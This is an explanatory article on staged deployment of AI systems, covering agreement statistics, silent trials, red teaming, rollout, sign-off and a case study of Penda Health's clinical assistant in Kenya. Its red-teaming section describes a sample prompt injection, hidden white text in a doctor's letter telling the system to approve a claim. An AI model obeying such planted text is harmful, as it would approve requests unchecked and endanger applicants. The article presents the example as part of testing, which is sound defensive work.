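# How AI systems are deployed in stages, from expert agreement to sign-off

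## What each stage tests and how it is measured

Staged deployment means releasing an AI system in steps. Each step widens the system's use or removes some human checking, and begins only after someone has examined evidence from the previous step. The decision point between two steps is called a gate. Each gate has criteria and a person or body that decides. Hospitals, car companies, software firms and public agencies work this way to some degree, under different names.

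Staged deployment is older than AI. Drug developers test a new compound for safety on a small group, then on patients for signs of an effect, then against the existing treatment in larger groups. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the modern demand for adequately sized trials with plans fixed beforehand to disasters such as thalidomide, which followed an era when people accepted a small trial without visible harm as evidence of safety. Software engineers use a similar method called a canary release, in which they give a new version to a small share of users first so that problems show up before it reaches everyone.

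Suppose that a public health insurer (an invented one) receives 2,000 requests a week for basic home equipment such as walking frames and shower chairs. Caseworkers approve about nine in ten and hold the rest, either to refuse them or to ask for more information. The insurer wants an AI system to read each form and the doctor's letter that comes with it. The system can approve a request or escalate it, which means handing it to a caseworker who decides. It cannot refuse anyone. Before it handles most requests alone, it goes through these stages:

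| Stage | Question it answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Offline comparison | Does the system decide past requests as caseworkers do? | Does it work on live requests, as they arrive? |
| Shadow mode | Does it work on live requests while nobody acts on its output? | Can somebody mislead it? |
| Red teaming | What makes it fail, and how badly? | How often does it fail in ordinary use? |
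| Limited release | What happens when its decisions take effect? | Is the remaining risk acceptable at full volume? |
| Sign-off | Who accepts that risk, and on what evidence? | Will the evidence still hold next year? |
| Wider release | Does performance last as applicants and software change? | When should the insurer withdraw it? |

Few medical AI systems have advanced far through stages like these. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, used AI classifiers to sort 8,532 registered trials into five levels of maturity, from tests on old records to semi-autonomous operation. Tests on old records made up 38% of the trials and silent tests on live cases another 21%, so in well over half of them the system's output did not affect patients' care.

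### Comparison with experts

The insurer begins with 1,000 closed requests. The system decides each one afresh, and so does an experienced caseworker who cannot see its answers. The results fall into four boxes:

| | Caseworker approves | Caseworker holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System approves | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| System escalates | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The agreement rate, which medical sources call concordance, is the share of cases in which the system and the expert reach the same decision. Here it is (850 + 50) / 1,000, or 90%. A program that approved every request without reading it would also score 90%.

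Sensitivity and specificity measure the two kinds of mistake separately. Sensitivity is the share of problem cases that the system catches. The caseworker held 100 requests and the system escalated 50 of them, so its sensitivity is 50%. Specificity is the share of unproblematic cases that the system leaves alone, which is 850 out of 900, or 94%. The insurer can raise one by moving the threshold at which the system escalates, but this lowers the other. How far to move it depends on how serious each mistake is. A needless escalation takes ten minutes of a caseworker's time, while a wrongful approval might give a frail person a chair that cannot carry their weight.

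Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for luck. Its formula is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement to expect if the two judges decided independently, each at their usual rate. Both judges here approve 90% of requests. By chance alone they would both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both hold 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, which makes 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The two judges have covered a little under half of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. *AdversaBench* (2026), a study of automated attacks on language models, gives the customary reading: above 0.8 is strong and 0.6 to 0.8 is moderate. The program that approves everything gets a kappa of zero.

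Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on how often each answer occurs. If the insurer had picked 1,000 requests of which each judge approved half, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same observed 90% would give a kappa of 0.80. When one answer dominates, chance agreement rises towards observed agreement and kappa becomes unstable. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tests software that extracts legal reasoning from court decisions, explains that small fluctuations can then push kappa below zero, and calls this a textbook case of the "kappa paradox" that Feinstein and Cicchetti described in 1990. Routine approvals are especially prone to this problem. An insurer that publishes all four boxes lets readers calculate every one of these figures, which is better than publishing only the most flattering one.

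The figures mean little until somebody has measured how often the experts agree with each other. Suppose a second caseworker reviews the same 1,000 requests and agrees with the first on 92%. On the 80 disputed requests, the system's answer can match only one of them, so its average agreement with the pair cannot exceed 96%. A system that matched one caseworker perfectly would have reproduced that person's habits, including the ones the colleague thinks mistaken.

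Some researchers now report how well human experts agree with one another alongside how well an AI grader agrees with them. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts label the same items and compared the AI grader's kappa with the kappas for the ten pairs of experts. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), an AI grader of literature surveys reached an average kappa of 0.65 with human experts, who reached 0.70 with one another. The grader's 0.65 would look middling by itself, but it is close to the level of agreement between experts, at least on that task.

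The choice of reference can change the result even more than the choice of statistic. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models to grade medical text. In one of them, an AI grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time, and either figure could fairly be described as agreement with experts.

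A system can also agree with experts and still be wrong. If the insurer's caseworkers rarely check an applicant's weight against the chair's limit, a system that has learned from their decisions will make the same omission, which will raise its agreement rate. Li and colleagues warn that, similarly, a grader from the same model family as the system it grades may miss the errors that family tends to make, and so score the system too highly. The only way to avoid this problem is to use a reference that does not depend on the judges, which for the insurer means equipment returns, injuries and successful appeals. These take months to collect, and a file of closed requests may not contain them.

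### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the system runs on live cases while the organisation records its outputs but does not act on them. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *STEP* (2026), which presents software for running silent trials in pathology, adds that the system is not changed during the trial and that clinicians cannot see its predictions. The trial tests things that old records don't show, such as whether the data arrive at all and in time to be useful. For example, the insurer's archive stores every form with its doctor's letter, but in live use the letter may arrive three days late as a crooked scan.

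Performance can fall sharply at this stage. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that examines ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which have an obstruction that will need surgery. It reached an AUROC of 0.90 on a randomly held-back fifth of the original data. (AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) The team then ran the model silently on 523 kidneys seen in the clinic between August and December 2020, and the AUROC was 0.50. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity 0%, because the model labelled every kidney obstructed.

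The held-back fifth of the images could not have exposed the problem, because it came from the same collection as the training images and shared their peculiarities. For the same reason, a good offline result in general does not carry over to live use, since it measures performance only on the archive.

A silent trial needs somebody to establish the right answers, and many trials are weak on this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, found 75 silent evaluations from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores such as AUROC, but far fewer checked outputs against what clinicians established on the spot, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The review found no formal guidelines for running such trials. If a team reports only that it ran a system in shadow mode for three months, the people deciding at the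 gate should ask what the outputs were compared with.

Hiding the AI's output makes shadow mode safe but limits what it can measure. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a study in Britain's National Health Service, kept the AI's findings from radiologists. This removed the risk of automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine, but it also meant the study could not measure how strong that bias would be. *AI as an intervention* argues that a silent trial can show how a model behaves under new conditions, but that testing whether it improves patients' outcomes requires prospective trials, ideally randomised ones, in which the model influences care.

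### What a clean sample proves

During the shadow period, a caseworker investigates 250 of the system's approvals, chosen at random, and finds no harmful decision. This does not prove that the system never makes one.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent cases include no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Any higher rate would produce a sample with no failures less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur credits its formal treatment to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. For 250 cases, the size of the case review in Utah's pilots of AI prescription renewal, the bound is 1.2%.

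The insurer's system would approve about 1,800 requests a week. A sample of 250 cases with no failures does not rule out a failure rate of 1.2%, which would mean about 22 harmful approvals a week, though the true rate may be far lower. Kaur's calculations show how little the sample does to distinguish between failure rates. A system that fails once in a hundred cases has an 8% chance of producing such a sample, and one that fails once in a thousand has a 78% chance.

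Tighter bounds need many more cases. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by the consequences of their failures, 29 clean trials bring the bound below 10%, 299 below 1% and 2,995 below 0.1%. Testing several criteria at once also requires more cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a separate limit for each critical error, such as a wrong amount or currency, and allows automatic processing only if the upper bound for each error is within its limit. With five limits and a 95% bound on each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 25%. One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the five bounds. Each bound must then hold with 99% confidence, which raises the number of clean cases needed to show a rate below 1% from 299 to 459.

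All of this assumes that the cases are independent, which they often are not. Suppose the 250 approvals came from 25 clinics, ten from each, and that failures cluster slightly by clinic because each clinic uses its own letter template. Kaur gives the usual correction, which divides the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1 the divisor is 1.9, so the 250 cases carry about as much information as 132 independent ones. The bound rises to roughly 2.3%. (Kaur treats this as a first approximation and prefers a model of the clustering itself.)

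The sample must also come from the population the claim is about. If the caseworker drew only from straightforward requests for walking frames, the 1.2% applies only to those requests. Kaur points out that a clean result sets no upper bound for other requests unless something links the two populations.

### Red teaming

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures, so a red team deliberately searches for inputs or situations that make a system fail. The insurer's red team might hide white text on a white background in a doctor's letter, instructing the system to approve the application. It might also submit an honest letter in which the dose of a medicine appears where the system expects the applicant's weight. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) stresses that Microsoft's red team imitates ordinary users who stumble into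 failures as well as attackers.

Suppose 40 of the red team's 60 doctored letters get through. The testers chose letters they expected to work, and real applicants send few like them, so the insurer can't conclude that its system fails 67% of the time. The count depends as much on the testers' skill and patience as on the system.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on how testers count attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison in which one attack method got 392 attempts at each harmful request and its rival got one scored response. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. Repeated sampling can produce a high success rate even without an attack. When the team sent plain requests to a small Llama 2 model and sampled 50 answers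 to each at a high randomness setting, at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests.

A red team's failure to break the system is just as hard to convert into a rate. Kaur counts a hundred probes by one expert as a single trial if the expert adapts each probe to the last answer, because the probes are not independent. Using n = 100 in the rule of three would therefore be wrong. A new trial has to start again with a different tester or a new random seed, with nothing carried over.

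A red team can prove that a failure exists and provide enough detail for somebody to fix it. Bullwinkel and colleagues record the system they tested, the kind of person they imitated, the steps to reproduce the failure, the weakness that caused it and the resulting impact. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires such documentation of stress tests, for example on images badly distorted by a metal implant, before researchers apply for the stage after shadow mode.

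Teams then rank the findings. *CART* (2026), an automated red-teaming system, scores each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, for how widely the damage could spread and for how reliably testers can reproduce it. It then combines these scores with a measure of confidence in a weighted average. Users can set the weights themselves, so an organisation that keeps the default without thinking about it is still making a choice about safety. With equal weights and full confidence, for example, a failure that could kill someone but is narrow and hard to reproduce (5, 1 and 1) scores 3.0 out of 5, while a nuisance that could spread widely and is easy to reproduce (2, 4 and 4) scores 3.75.

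The AI developer Anthropic handled this problem differently in its July 2026 draft scale for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Assessors score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort a working attack requires, and how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. They add the scores to get a provisional level from 0 to 4. They may raise that level, for instance when a single output is dangerous enough, but they may not lower it. This seems the sounder rule for a gate, because assessors are usually under pressure to give lower scores near a launch date.

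### Limited release and rollback

Before the limited release, the system's approvals do not affect who receives a shower chair. In the limited release they take effect, at first for 5% of requests, and the insurer can observe for the first time how caseworkers and clinics respond. Caseworkers may start to approve any request the system has not escalated without reviewing it carefully. Clinics may discover which phrases get a quick approval and use them in every letter.

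The 5% should be chosen at random. If managers hand over the easy requests, the results will make the system look better than it is, and the next stage will introduce all the hard ones at once. The insurer should also write down the criteria for stopping the release before it begins, because a team that waits until problems appear will be setting them under pressure. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) puts a limited rollout with preset stopping criteria after the shadow stage.

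Rare failures take a long time to detect in a small release. If the release covers 5% of 2,000 weekly requests, the system handles 100 a week and approves about 90. Even if a caseworker checks every approval after it goes out, the insurer needs 33 weeks to collect the 2,995 clean cases required for an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. Most organisations will not wait that long, and they should report the bound they accepted instead.

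Rollback means returning users to the previous version. For the insurer, this means caseworkers handle the requests again, so rollback works only while enough of them remain. It also doesn't undo the consequences of the system's decisions. To find the unsafe chairs already in people's bathrooms, the insurer needs a list of every approval the system made.

### Sign-off

Sign-off is recorded approval by a named person or body that is accountable for the decision. It settles who accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards, but it produces no new data about the system. After 33 clean weeks, the insurer could still face nearly two harmful approvals a week at full volume, and someone has to decide whether that is tolerable. The caseworkers' own error rate would be a sensible comparison, if anyone has measured it.

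A named person must be accountable for the sign-off, because a record that "the project board was content" leaves nobody to ask when something goes wrong. That person must also have the power to refuse. If the contract is already signed and half the caseworkers have been given notice, the approval is a formality. The criteria must be written down before the results are known, since people who choose the standard afterwards can make almost any result look like a pass. For this reason, Kaur recommends fixing the categories of harm, the sampling plan and the decision criteria in advance. Waymo's twelve criteria for approving a driverless deployment are an example of a written list. There must also be a record of the version approved, the evidence, the risks accepted and the conditions for withdrawal.

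Kaur also shows how to calculate a sample size from how much worse the decider considers an unsafe release than an unnecessary delay. The decider has to state this ratio, because the calculation doesn't supply it. For example, a regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad, and who initially thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, needs 915 cases with no failures before approving a system. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the regulator needs 9,204.

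There is little evidence of how organisations handle this in practice. In the chest X-ray study, the hospitals' governance teams approved the shadow deployment, and the findings went into a safety case under a health service standard. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many calls for clear ownership, reporting lines and rules for retiring a system, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor or retire models in routine use.

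Sign-off also expires in practice, even if it has no formal end date. Zhou notes that suppliers release new versions of language models and that reference documents change, so a product's behaviour can shift without any visible change in its own code. If the insurer's supplier updates the underlying model during the wider release, the insurer is no longer using the version that the decider approved and has to repeat at least some of the earlier tests.

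### Tuning, rebuilding and test sets that wear out

When a system misses a criterion, its makers usually tune or rebuild it and try again. Tuning means changing thresholds, prompts, model weights or training data while keeping the system's design and its definition of the task. Rebuilding means changing the design, the inputs, the target it predicts or its role in the work. The insurer would be tuning its system if it lowered the threshold for escalation. It would be rebuilding the system if it added the applicant's weight as an input, changed the target from caseworkers' decisions to injuries, or had the system sort the queue without approving anything.

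Tuning cannot make up for something missing from the design. For example, if the form has no field for the applicant's weight, lowering the threshold will catch more unsafe chairs only by escalating more applications of every kind.

Choosing the right remedy requires finding the cause of the problem, and first guesses can be wrong. Kwong and colleagues noticed that the infants in their silent trial were younger than those in the training data and that the affected side differed. They modestly rebuilt the model to include age and side as inputs, but the AUROC only rose from 0.50 to 0.51. They then found that the training images were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs before the model read them raised the AUROC to 0.84 with the original inputs and 0.85 with age and side added, which showed that the original design was adequate.

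The team was right to keep testing after the model reached 0.85, because it had found the repair by working on those same 523 kidneys, which partly explained the good score. It retrained the model on both collections and ran a second silent trial on 711 new kidneys, where the version with added inputs reached 0.91, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%.

Teams that skip that step overfit to the test set, meaning they fit the system to the particular cases in the test rather than to the population those cases came from. This can happen even when everyone is honest and nobody trains on the test data. Suppose a team has twenty versions of the insurer's system, each of which decides 90% of requests correctly. On a test of 250 requests, luck moves a typical score by about two percentage points. If the versions err independently, the best of the twenty will score around 93.5% on average,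 and the team will pick that version. Versions of one system tend to share errors, which shrinks the gap between the winning score and the true 90%, but the bias is always upward.

Patching the system and rerunning the same test is worse. Suppose the first test finds five harmful approvals in 250 requests. The team writes a rule for each, reruns the same 250 requests and gets zero. The rule of three would now give an upper bound of 1.2% on the rate of harmful approvals, but that bound would be meaningless because the team has just fixed the failures in these requests, so they are no longer a random sample.

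Fresh cases solve most of this problem, and Kaur suggests that independent bodies hold test sets back under controlled access. But fresh cases do not stop a team from drawing new samples until one shows no failures. With a true failure rate of 1%, a single sample of 250 cases has an 8% chance of showing no failures. Over ten samples, the chance that at least one shows no failures is 57%, so the record at the gate should include the number of attempts.

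## Penda Health's clinical assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree but diagnoses and prescribes independently. Since February 2024 these clinicians have had access to AI Consult, a system that Penda built on OpenAI's language models. It reads the notes of a visit and comments on possible mistakes. Penda rebuilt the system after a year, released the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and then hosted a second randomised trial that measured patients' health. Physicians who read the records found fewer errors when clinicians had the tool, but neither study showed that patients recovered more often.

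### Why Penda replaced the first version

The first version gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. A button in the electronic record offered several prompts, including a full consultation, a one-paragraph summary and a management plan. The software sent the visit details to the model without the patient's name, and the answer appeared in a text box. Before launch, Penda's technology team red-teamed the prompts in a test environment. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that the most important safeguards told the model about local conditions, and that overlong instructions made its answers less accurate.

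Penda also reviewed 100 answers from real visits and found none harmful, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). By the rule of three, 100 clean cases are compatible with a harm rate of up to 3%. In a later, larger review, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had a panel of physicians read 1,469 records from July to September 2024 (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, 2026). The panel found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of them (95% interval 6.5% to 9.3%), although follow-up found no patient who came to harm.

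If the true rate of harm were 7.8%, a random sample of 100 would contain no cases about three times in 10,000, so chance is unlikely to explain Penda's result. More likely, the two groups of reviewers meant different things by harm or read different kinds of answer. The panel had major safety concerns about just 2.5% of the records, and an audit of 100 that counted only those would find none about 8% of the time. Even the major concerns were often matters of judgement, and a single evaluator raised 10 of the 37. Penda advertised for the panel's physicians on 30 January 2025, the day the second version went live, so their findings came too late to inform the decision to launch it.

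The panel also compared the notes before and after each consultation with the model. In 62% of visits the advice changed nothing. Clinicians acted on about a fifth of the advice that could have made a patient safer, but adopted 58% of the harmful advice at least in part. Agweyu and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Clinicians had to press a button to consult the model, and in many visits they didn't. Its use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months of 2024, mainly in difficult or unclear cases. Clinicians often didn't consult it when a case looked familiar, so those who were confident but mistaken got no warning. Obong’o and colleagues advised future developers to look for alternatives to a tool that runs only on request.

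In early 2025 Penda introduced a rebuilt version that checks every visit automatically instead of advising only on request. It still used OpenAI's GPT-4o, but its output changed from an essay to a graded alert. Tuning the old prompts could have improved the answers, but the system would still have missed the visits in which nobody pressed the button.

### How a check works

A check starts when the clinician moves from one part of the record to the next. The software sends the notes so far to the model, including the patient's age, vital signs, history, test results, diagnosis and prescriptions, but no identifying details. It also sends standing instructions about diseases common in Kenya, local treatment guidelines and Penda's own procedures. The model returns a colour, its reasoning and a recommendation. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern,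 which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert appears as a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

OpenAI gives the example of a child whose diagnosis of tonsillitis left out the anaemia shown by a blood test in the record. The model returned a red alert and recommended further investigation, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. The clinician could also have dismissed the pop-up without changing the record. When a clinician changes an entry, the check runs again and the alert's colour may change.

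The colours are separated by written definitions rather than numerical cut-offs. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), who later tested the system in a trial, explain that the prompt defines each level of severity with rules and worked examples, and that Penda keeps a record of each version of the prompt. To make red alerts rarer, someone has to rewrite these definitions and see how the model applies them.

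Penda's first design had only red pop-ups. In tests before release, the system made many useful comments of moderate importance, so Penda added the yellow bell, which doesn't interrupt anyone. It added the green tick because clinicians were pausing in case an alert was still on its way. After release, Penda tuned the prompts further. For example, the system had been flagging missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Clinicians could rate each response, and the share of negative ratings fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7%.

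Independent physicians' reviews provide a stricter test of the colours. The physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended on red, 35% that ended on yellow and 21% that ended on green. For treatment, the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%. For the choice of laboratory tests and other investigations, they were 29%, 33% and 31%, so the colour was no guide to errors there. Even for treatment, a clinician who takes green to mean there are no errors will be wrong about a third of the time by these physicians' standards.

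### The rollout to half the clinicians

Penda's leaders approved a wider pilot because of the 100-case audit, which had examined the earlier version of the tool, and because clinicians would still make every final decision. An ethics committee and Kenya's Ministry of Health approved the research on the rollout, but the national medical device regulator later ruled that the product was outside its remit. The judgement that the tool was safe enough for patients was therefore largely Penda's own.

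The rollout began on 30 January 2025 in the 15 clinics in Nairobi County. Within each clinic, Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians the tool. In the end, 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. Randomising within clinics matters because Penda's clinics serve different populations. Randomising clinicians rather than patients reduces the risk that a clinician will learn from an alert and apply the lesson to patients in the comparison group. Clinicians without the tool can still learn from colleagues who have it, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. One clinician remarked that better notes had had "a ripple effect on non users of AI".

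For the comparison group, Penda ran AI Consult in shadow mode. The system made the same checks and recorded the same colours, but did not show them to clinicians. Penda could count the alerts that would have appeared and see how often clinicians corrected the problem without a prompt. In an ordinary silent trial nobody sees the output, but here a similar group did, so the difference between the groups measured the effect of showing it to clinicians.

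The first month, to 28 February, was an induction period in which clinicians got used to the tool and Penda fixed it. In the main period, from 1 March to 18 April, managers and colleagues actively encouraged clinicians to use it. OpenAI puts the total at 39,849 visits, but the patient-flow numbers add up to 39,579, with 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without. The discrepancy seems to come from two swapped digits in the count of visits with the tool, and it does not affect the results.

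During the rollout, Penda's clinical quality team reviewed every staff report of harm or possible harm. Seven reports came from the group with the tool and five from the comparison group, and the team found no case in which the AI's advice had caused harm. Two patients had died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the comparison group. The system had produced several red alerts, but it was running in shadow mode, so nobody could see them. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels, seen during the induction period by a clinician who had the tool. The model had recommended oxygen, but red alerts were not yet displaying reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Staff reports are an imprecise measure of harm, and twelve are too few to establish how often the tool causes it.

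### Fewer errors in the records

To measure the quality of care, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read 5,666 randomly chosen records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, with 1 or 2 counting as an error. The table shows how much lower the error rate was in the group with the tool, relative to the comparison group.

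| Part of the visit | Reduction in induction period (95% interval) | Reduction in main period (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% (4.5% to 27.3%) | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7% to 23.6%) | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that in the main period treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 50%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. The scale was strict, since even a needlessly broad antibiotic or a slightly wrong dose counted as an error. Adjusting for clinic, clinician and type of patient barely changed the results for diagnosis and treatment, but the reduction in history-taking errors shrank to 25%, and the reduction in investigation errors was no longer statistically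 significant.

The physicians judged the notes and never saw the patients. If a clinician listened to a child's chest but didn't write it down, the record contained an error, although the care may have been fine. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end, so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, could come from better note-taking. The treatment result is harder to explain this way, because the physicians also found fewer wrong prescriptions.

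The physicians also often disagreed with one another. When two of them rated the same record, their kappa for whether it contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, well below the usual threshold for moderate agreement. This probably didn't create the difference between the groups, because raters who err at random and don't know which group they are reading tend to obscure a real difference. But it means that a second physician would have disputed many of the individual errors that the first one identified.

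OpenAI paid for this study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, and its staff wrote the report together with Penda's. Both organisations had an interest in a good result. The physicians did not know which group each record came from, which limits how much that interest could affect the result. The analysis code is public, though the patient data are not. OpenAI's models also graded the records, and their grades showed larger benefits than the physicians' did. By GPT-4.1's grades, for example, treatment errors fell by 21.5%. One possible reason is that clinicians had revised their notes until they passed one OpenAI model's checks, and another OpenAI model then graded them.

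Patient-reported outcomes differed little between the groups. Penda telephoned patients eight days after the visit and reached about 39%. Of those, 3.8% in the group with the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unplanned return visits were also about equally common. Patients' reports are an imperfect measure of care. Patients whom the physicians judged to have received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they went home with the antibiotic they had hoped for.

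The tool also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without, which matters in a clinic with a queue.

### What training and follow-up changed

Penda's managers mainly tracked the share of visits in which the last check was still red. At the start, it was between 35% and 40% both in the group that saw the alerts and in the comparison group, where the assistant ran in shadow mode without showing them. Displaying the alerts had therefore made hardly any difference. Without shadow mode, Penda would have known only that clinicians left many red alerts unresolved.

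Staff went to every clinic to find out why. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, too late for advice about the prescription. The system had also become slow because many clinicians were using it at once, a problem that no test before the release had revealed. Penda rewrote the code so that answers arrived in under three seconds on average. From March, experienced colleagues coached the others each week, and managers praised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well. Each clinician with the tool received a personal figure for unresolved red alerts and a ranking against colleagues, and several were surprised by how they compared.

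The share of visits left on red then fell to 20% in the group with the tool, while it stayed near 40% in the comparison group. Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group. However, the rate rose again towards the end among the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved.

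OpenAI and Penda credit much of the benefit to this campaign. The reduction in treatment errors was three times as large in the main period as during induction, which is consistent with that explanation. But the intervals for the two periods overlap, and the campaign coincided with faster software, better prompts and a month of practice. Penda did not randomise the coaching but gave it to every clinician with the tool, so the study cannot separate its effect from those of the other changes.

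Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts also rewards them for clearing alerts, whether or not the patient benefits. The physicians' ratings offer some reassurance, because they also showed fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. A better check would be a measure of patients' health that neither the clinician nor the model can influence by editing a note.

### The trial that measured patients' health

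A trial of this kind began at all 16 clinics on 22 April 2025, four days after the main period ended. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed the results of 9,347 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

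The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered unresolved symptoms that brought patients back, unplanned emergency or hospital care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Pairs of Kenyan family physicians judged each reported case without knowing its group. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

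The raw count and the adjusted estimate thus point in opposite directions. Patients in the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. Adjusting for this is sound practice, but the result favours the tool only after the adjustment. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which a reader could easily take to mean that fewer patients had one.

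The trial was too small to detect a realistic benefit. Its planners chose a sample that could detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from software that comments on notes. The researchers partly blame a lower failure rate than they had anticipated, but the control group's rate was 2.0%, the figure their calculation assumed. Bilal Mateen, a co-author who works for PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The trial recruited some 9,700 patients in twelve weeks, and at that pace recruitment would take more than three years. Newer models have already overtaken the May 2025 release of GPT-4o used in the trial, and a three-year trial would report on a model no longer in use.

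The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The authors conclude that any benefit is probably modest, which may well be right. But about 20 in 1,000 patients had a treatment failure without the tool, so 13 fewer would be a large improvement, and the trial cannot quite rule it out. The 14-day follow-up may also be too short to show some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a baby with an apparent cold and a fast heartbeat. A yellow alert prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If she had missed it, he might have seemed well two weeks later.

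The trial supports the earlier study's findings on the quality of records, this time with raters whom OpenAI had not chosen. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that a record contained an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds that it contained an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But clinicians with the tool were no better at using antibiotics correctly for fever, diagnosing high blood pressure or recognising malnutrition in children. They did spend 15 US cents less per patient on antibiotics, which more than covered the model's 4-cent cost.

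Clinicians in this trial had no extra incentives to use the tool. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. Coaching like that in the earlier rollout might have produced a larger effect on patients, but no trial has tested this. The first version of the tool had been available throughout the network, and many clinicians in the control group had probably used the second in the weeks before the trial. Anything they learned from the tool would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

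Safety monitoring was more independent than in the earlier rollout. An outside board examined the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. There were 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and reviewers linked none to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

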